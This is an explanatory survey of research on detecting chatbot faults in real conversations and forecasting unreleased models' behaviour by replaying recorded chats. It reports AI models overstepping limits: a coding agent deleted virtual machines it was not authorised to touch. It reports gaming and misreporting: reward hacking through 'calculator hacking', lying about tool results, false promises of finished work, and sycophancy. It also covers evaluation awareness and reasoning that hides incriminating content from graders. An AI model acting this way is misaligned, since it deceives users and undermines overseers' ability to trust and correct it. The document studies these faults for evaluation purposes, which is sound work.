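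The researchers then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like and is used to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the reply that the preference model rated highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training a chatbot with that preference model therefore probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't remove it either.

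Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the new models may not have caused it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

### Looking for faults in users' reactions

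Sharma and colleagues decided in advance which harms to look for, whereas OpenAI tried a search that could also find faults nobody had thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how graders read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data. The graders look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain it, and then group similar faults together.

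In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to keep working on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work in the background. The user waited for hours and grew increasingly frustrated. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and eventually admitted that it couldn't do the work. The grader inferred from these contradictions that the promises had been false.

Another user asked for an Excel macro (a small program) to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without checking what the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and came back to complain that all the data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code might well have missed the fault.

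Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan doesn't report how many conversations were compared or how common violations were in either group, so the rates could have been about 1% and 2%, or 10% and 20%.

Doubling the odds of finding a fault helps a team decide what to read first, but most faults would still be in other conversations. If users' moods worsen in a tenth of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to break the rules, they would make up only about 18% of all rule-breaking conversations.

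OpenAI compared the graders' judgments with those of human experts, using real conversations and others from testers who tried to provoke faults. As a grader, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. But OpenAI deliberately included more faults in this test than ordinary traffic contains, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary traffic.

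A user's mood is also a poor indicator of harm to someone else. In one case, ChatGPT gave a user advice on how to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply, and might have missed it if the user had been more cheerful.

### Faults that users don't notice

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures a search of users' reactions would miss. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations, counting simple errors as well as bad conduct. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures and a clear sign in only 12%. The rest were mixed.

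The 79% figure overstates how often people overlook a fault. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible dropped to 50%. The most common invisible failure was "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops replying. People also stop replying when they have what they need, so the grader may have counted some satisfied users as walkaways.

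To check the labels, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-5.4 judge 10,000 of the same conversations. The two models agreed 94% of the time on whether a failure had occurred and whether it was visible, but both worked from a shared list of signs, such as whether the user had expressed frustration, and did not reread the conversations. When they worked from the transcripts alone, agreement fell to 86%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the labels correct, since two models can make the same mistake.

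The ChatGPT models in WildChat date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The new replies contained far fewer failures, but most of the remaining ones were still invisible. The high share of invisible failures means little, because no user saw the new replies or had a chance to object to them.

### Is it the model or its users?

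As with the coding agents in SWE-chat, one model may show more faults than another only because its users ask for different things.

Such differences between users can be large. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from Chatbot Arena's website. Users were 13 times as likely to insult, threaten or otherwise abuse some models as others. This gap was much wider in users' opening messages than after the model had replied, so most of the gap must have come from differences in who used each model.

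Zeng and colleagues also found that, for 20 of the 23 models, users were more likely to turn hostile after the model apologised. The apology itself may irritate users, but models usually apologise after making a mistake, so the mistake may be what angers users. Observation alone can't separate the two explanations.

The same difficulty affects a more recent study of Claude, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000, so that heavy users wouldn't dominate the results. It then selected the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

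Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude may be more inclined to flatter people on those two subjects, or people may make more claims about them that it ought to challenge.

Anthropic has since trained newer models on examples of personal guidance. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that sycophancy fell in other subjects too. The comparison is fair only if both models received similar requests.

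### What happened after the chat

Most conversations end before their effects are known. A user may act on bad advice the next day and never report back, or show it to a friend who talks her out of following it.

Sharma and colleagues searched for conversations that showed an effect on users. In 0.048% of the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, often one that Claude had validated. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them. In 0.018%, users had done something they regretted. Several had sent messages that Claude wrote and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

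The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since most people have no reason to come back and report what happened. They found no case of a user clearly making a moral judgment against his own values. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because someone who adopts a chatbot's moral opinions may come to think of them as his own. The researchers also had only a handful of known cases to test these classifiers on, so the check was more limited than the one for disempowerment potential.

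Researchers can learn more about outcomes when they have many conversations from the same person and know what happened to that person. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) draws on a Stanford collection of 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, an average of about 250 each. Researchers can use these conversations to trace how a person's belief grew over time, which a single transcript seldom allows. But everyone in the collection had reported harm, so the collection can't show how often chatbots harm people or whether these 19 would have been well without a chatbot.

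## Can recorded conversations predict how an unreleased model will behave?

A developer can make a rough forecast by cutting each recorded conversation off after a user's message, having the unreleased model write the next reply, and counting the faults. When OpenAI tried this on its own models, the forecasts usually showed whether a fault would become much more or much less common. Overall, though, they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, and one forecast was 21 times too low.

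In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI call the method deployment simulation. Outsiders can't check most of their results because the conversations are private.

### The method in five steps

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare forty suppliers, and it falsely promises to keep working in the background, as it did in one past conversation OpenAI studied. OpenAI wants to know whether its next model will do the same.

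The researchers first sample recent conversations with the current model. They pick users' messages at random and delete everything after each chosen message. The remaining text is called a conversation prefix. In this case, it contains the request about the suppliers but not the false promise.

In the second step, the unreleased model reads the prefix and writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real ChatGPT. It writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

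Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.

Fourth, the researchers add any important new faults to their list. They write instructions for a grader, a language model that labels replies for one fault, and then freeze them. If the grader finds 20 false promises in 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

Finally, after the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the audit missed an important kind of fault, whether each known fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones.

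Few safety tests include anything like this last step. Real use can prove a forecast of 10 false promises per 100,000 replies wrong, but it can't do the same for a 95% score on a set of difficult prompts, because the score doesn't predict how often the model will fail in real use. Even a perfect forecast predicts only how many false promises the grader will count. If the grader misses half of them both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate will still match.

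### Calculator hacking

The method began as OpenAI's "production evaluations", which Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described on the company's alignment blog in December 2025. They wanted tests that models would not recognise as tests, and a way to find new faults before release. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of their fault categories.

GPT-5.1 Thinking, released to ChatGPT users in November 2025, had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Suppose someone asks how much a 3.5% increase would add to a monthly rent of £940. The model enters the sum into the browser tool, gets £32.90, and acts as though it had looked something up. The answer is correct and would pass an arithmetic test, but the user may believe that the model consulted a source.

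The researchers named this "calculator hacking" and classed it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earns a high score in training instead of what its developers wanted. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release. GPT-5.1 produced the hacking when it wrote its own replies, so the recorded conversations did not need to contain any. A developer who only read the old conversations would have learned about the old model's faults instead.

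This is a single success, with a fairly common fault, and it came after the researchers knew about the problem. They call it limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. At that rate, a new fault would have appeared about 20 times. Counting the prediction as a success therefore assumes that the audit notices any new fault that appears at least ten times.

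Calculator hacking also persisted after OpenAI knew about it. The graders found it in 11.0 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after exclusions for privacy and technical reasons. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer.

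The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The others include lying about a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished work and asking needless questions to put off a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for misaligned behaviour it also read the chain of thought.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could have adjusted their method, even unintentionally, to fit results they already had. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts, scoring rules and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

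The revised forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but they came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumed that each fault would be exactly as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Scores on these prompts aren't rates in normal use, so the researchers converted them with a formula:

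log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

They estimated α and β separately for each fault from three earlier models, which is very few points for fitting a line, so this conversion could easily go wrong. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 11.4. Difficult prompts might compare better with the simulation if there were data from more earlier models.

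### Will a fault become more or less common?

Before releasing a model, a developer may care most about which faults will get worse. Both methods could address 13 cases in which a fault's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

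The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a decrease, as did the difficult prompts, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts about extremism, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without these three cases, the difficult prompts gave seven correct predictions out of ten and the simulation gave nine, a much smaller difference.

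Extremism was also so rare that a handful of replies could determine whether its rate appeared to rise or fall. The simulation correctly predicted an increase in GPT-5.4, but its forecast was 1.3 per 100,000, or about two replies if the researchers replayed all 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2.

When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 16. Across all 20 categories, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly. Most of these cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

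### How close were the predicted rates?

Across the three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some faults are always far more common than others, and any method that reproduces this pattern will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

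The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts, all per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Saying it is being tested (in its reasoning) | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
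| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's rate would have been far too low. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

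To compare the methods formally, the researchers used a score called negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real outcome was under each forecast. If p is the forecast rate and q the real one, the average score per reply is

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better. Common faults affect the score much more than rare ones, so a few categories can determine the result. Deployment simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

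Three categories largely determined the result. Measured in hundred-thousandths, the simulation gained 97 on lying about tools but lost 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. It lost 65 over all 20 categories, but it would have nearly tied with the other method without calculator hacking and come out ahead without fabricated facts. The test provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall, but it is too weak to show that the two methods are equally good.

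Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed more. Its predictions were closer than the old rates to the new ones in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This division favours the simulation, because using the old rates means predicting no change, which is bound to do poorly in categories chosen because they changed. A developer also doesn't know in advance which faults will become much more or less common.

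Against the difficult prompts, the simulation's rates were better in six of nine categories. The p-values for both comparisons changed as the researchers revised the forecasts and corrected mistakes:

| Version of the comparison | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
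| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections made the researchers' own method look worse. They had miscalculated the estimates from difficult prompts and had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because they fixed these errors after seeing the outcomes, they say the final win over difficult prompts doesn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis. The forecasts made before release, the kind a developer would use, did not clearly beat either alternative.

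### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages from those in the recorded conversations, or because the simulation doesn't run the model the way the real service does. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own post-release conversations.

Let A be GPT-5.4's fault rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Let B be its rate when it continues its own recorded conversations in the simulation, and C its rate in real use. Then

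A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B come from the same model in the same simulation, so the ratio A / B shows the effect of using older prefixes. B and C come from the same model in the same kinds of conversation, so B / C shows the effect of the replay environment. If old prefixes double the rate and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel out and the forecast is right by luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than predicted, so the environment must have accounted for at least an eightfold error. The researchers suspect that they sampled replies through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. It makes sense that the calculator hacking forecast was affected most,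 since the behaviour depends on how the model uses its browser.

This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. But GPT-5.4 came out only a few months after GPT-5.2, and people used both in much the same ways. A model with quite new abilities might attract very different requests, and the older prefixes could then cause much larger errors.

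More recent conversations may improve predictions. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the researchers began measuring GPT-5.4. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

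### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model with "evaluation awareness" recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than it would with a real user. Deployment simulation should reduce this awareness because everything the model reads before its reply comes from a real conversation.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete record and asked whether the record came from real use or a test. They also used automated monitors to search the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone was grading or overseeing the model.

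The traditional tests included scenarios designed to tempt models into scheming, impossible coding tasks, mathematics competitions and SWE-bench, a set of software problems.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
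| Model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

According to OpenAI, the detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

It mostly recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

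The detector's figures show how easy the tests are to recognise when someone asks, but they don't show that the model was thinking about being tested during the task. In SWE-bench and the other ability tests, the monitors found no statements about being tested for alignment, although the detector recognised nearly every test. The alignment tests are more worrying because metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of their records, and the monitors judged that it affected the model's decisions more often than in simulated conversations.

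The comparison also had an advantage over a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations with users. When a developer tests an unreleased model, the earlier replies in each conversation come from its predecessor. The new model might detect that these replies are unlike its own, although this can't happen when the prefix contains only the user's first message.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

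A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers. One task may take hundreds of these tool calls, and each result affects what the agent does next. Suppose an employee asked an agent in March to delete old test data from a shared server. By May the server has changed, so nobody can repeat the task exactly. An unreleased model with access to the live server could also do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

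The researchers addressed this by having a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to list the files on the server, the second model writes a plausible list. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the model under test, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

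To make the simulator convincing, the researchers gave it the record of the original task, so it could return the same result whenever the new agent made the same call, including any errors or lost connections. They also gave it a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where commands could run safely. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services.

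Realism was tested by giving a GPT-5.4 judge two endings to the same prefix, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

That is good evidence that GPT-5.4 cannot reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones. A more capable judge might still find differences, and the result came after eight rounds in which the researchers improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge.

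A simulated run can also look realistic but give the wrong fault rate. If the simulator never produces the unusual error that can lead an agent to bypass a security check, the run will look normal and the fault won't appear. A better check than realism is to simulate a model whose real behaviour is already known. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its fault rates were similar to those in real use, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars".

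### Using public conversations instead

Most researchers can't access ChatGPT's private conversations, but anyone can download the WildChat collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for every one. They then compared the fault rates in these replies with those in ChatGPT.

Estimates of fault rates based on public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. If the true rate of a fault was 10 in every 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat estimate would be about 4 or 24. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a close comparison.

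These results are better than one might expect from such old data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user had only said hello. Even so, GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on these old prompts was similar to its rate in ChatGPT. An outsider with WildChat could therefore have found the fault, provided they could see how the model had used its tools.

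Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which makes some faults harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was too small to be statistically clear. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it increased the error most in estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty, as one would expect, because the reply alone may not show that the model was uncertain.

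WildChat is much less useful for predicting faults connected with agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll examined six such faults, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and report prediction errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. That is hard to reconcile with the main study's average error of 2.5 across misaligned behaviour, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. The researchers clearly show that the six were harder to predict, and WildChat's mostly short chats contain little of the work in which agents go wrong.

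Public conversations also make it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. The resulting ranking of the models largely agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios.

They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing that judge with o3 reversed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might have the same bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

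### How OpenAI has used the forecasts

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released. OpenAI included early estimates from replayed conversations in its cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the method a larger role and uses it to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models.

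The card compares two simulations, rather than a simulation with real use. Sol and GPT-5.5 each continued conversations that users had started with GPT-5.5. If the replay environment makes a fault look half as common for both models, the ratio between their rates will still be right, but it will be wrong if the environment affects the models differently.

The card forecasts that Sol will produce content OpenAI doesn't allow at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. The clearest predicted changes are a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in bad replies about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. The card also forecasts that Sol will misrepresent finished work about 30% less often and conceal uncertainty 10% less often.

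OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold, which a fault with no real change would pass one time in ten, and didn't adjust for testing many faults at once. If the card covered about 20 faults, as the earlier study did, chance alone would produce about two apparent changes. The smaller changes may therefore not be real.

To check the simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations and compared the fault rates in these continuations with those in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

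The simulation found no calculator hacking by Sol, but an earlier version underestimated this fault by a factor of 21, which makes the result less reassuring.

OpenAI also skipped an important part of the method by not reporting whether its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 had come true. It said it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and that it would prioritize such checks in future cards. Improving the simulation is sensible, but if every new version makes the old forecasts impossible to check, readers can't learn how far to trust the next ones.

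The card's forecasts for coding agents were more worrying. OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue the same recorded tasks from its own employees, using simulated tools. It then rated any misaligned action from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without asking. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although they remained rare.

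In this case OpenAI's employees were already working with Sol, so OpenAI could compare the forecast with real use, where it saw increases of similar size. One user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost.

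The simulated runs for Sol were also a little less convincing than those in the earlier study. The judge, this time Sol itself, mistook them for the real ones 42% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the coding simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than a task required.

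Astra may well be safer, since it also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other alignment tests. But OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the graders rely on to decide whether an action was misaligned. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from graders missing more misaligned actions.

Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September that Astra also mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did. This makes replayed conversations more valuable if they are as hard for Astra to recognise as they were for GPT-5.2. However, the published comparison of real, simulated and traditional tests covers only GPT-5.2, and a newer model may be better at recognising replayed conversations.

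## Which failures do these tests miss?

A developer who replays 100,000 conversations with an unreleased model can miss a failure because it is too rare to turn up, or because the old conversations don't include a situation where it could occur. The test can also miss failures if the developer chose or trained the model to do well on it.

### How rare is too rare to see?

Suppose an unreleased model answers 100,000 conversation prefixes and the grader finds no false promises of background work. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n clean replies is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about

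upper bound = 3/n

If 100,000 replies contain no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is 0.003%, which matches the figure Sheahan and Carroll give for their replays of WildChat. In a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a fault at that rate would occur 3,000 times a day.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion.

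| Replies tested | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

These bounds are optimistic because they assume the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. They also assume the replayed conversations are a random sample of those the model will have. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample left out Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, so finding no failures in it would be no evidence about those.

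The bound is weaker still for kinds of fault that nobody has listed. By the 3/n rule, the clean audit of GPT-5.4's 700,000 conversations would give a bound of about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues claimed a looser bound of 0.003%, because they allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault and for the possibility that the audit would miss any fault seen fewer than ten times.

### Searching where failures are likely

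Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future simulations. A developer would sort conversations into groups by risk, replay more of the risky ones, and weight each group's result by its share of real traffic.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, and 90% of these failures happen in the 1% of conversations that involve deleting or moving someone's data. The failure rate in this group is then 90 times the overall rate. If the developer tests a million replies and takes 900,000 of them from this group, it can expect about eight failures, compared with 0.1 if it chooses all million at random.

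The developer has only 100,000 replies left for the other 99% of conversations. If all of those replies are clean, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.003%, which is 300 times the rate the developer set out to measure and ten times the bound that a million clean random replies would have given. Stratified sampling therefore gives a good estimate of failures whose location the developer guessed correctly, but a worse estimate of other failures than random sampling would give.

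Guessing well is hard because, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out, nobody can draw the ideal groups without the true labels, which are unavailable when sampling begins. A developer would have to use a rough risk score instead. That score should decide only what to sample, not what counts as a failure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) follows this rule in a system for measuring banned content.

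A failure can also be rare because the model misbehaves on a given prompt only once in thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it did so at least once for 74% of them.

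Some of those may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. But the judge used here flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower than one in 10,000.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. The researchers reduced the cost by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampling from this unsafe version, and giving each harmful reply a weight:

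weight = chance that the original model writes the reply / chance that the unsafe version writes it

If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The researchers tested it only on single questions, not on long conversations or agents.

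They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, another of the five models, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A low failure rate on one recorded prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

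Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test at all. They first estimated each test prompt's chance p of producing a particular bad output, and converted it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the highest score in a batch of n prompts rises roughly linearly with ln n. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small batch and extended it to a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

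A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is better than no estimate. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, which is also the gap between a million test conversations and a billion real ones. However, their large and small batches came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask. A developer also has to name the bad output in advance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) described this kind of analysis as still at an early stage.

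### New tools and longer tasks

None of these methods helps with situations that the recorded conversations don't contain. Suppose a developer lets its next model make payments from a user's bank account. Few people asked the old model to pay a bill, because it couldn't, so there are hardly any such requests to replay, and stratified sampling can't help if there are none.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against assuming that the method would work if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly.

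The ChatGPT simulation can also miss failures in long tasks, because it covers only one reply. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. Testing 100,000 replies and finding no failures wouldn't rule out that rate, yet over a task of 1,000 steps the chance of harm would be about 1% if the steps were independent. It could be higher, because an agent that has failed several times may try things it wouldn't have tried at first.

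OpenAI's simulated tools let an agent work through a whole recorded coding task, but people chose those tasks with an earlier agent's abilities in mind, so they may not reveal failures that depend on newer abilities. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI then paused access and built new tests from the failures. To find such failures earlier, a developer has to invent scenarios that use the new abilities, and it may not think of the right ones.

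### Choosing the model with the fewest faults

A developer might simulate ten checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and release the one with the fewest faults. That checkpoint's low fault count would be partly due to luck, as with the results of private variants on Chatbot Arena.

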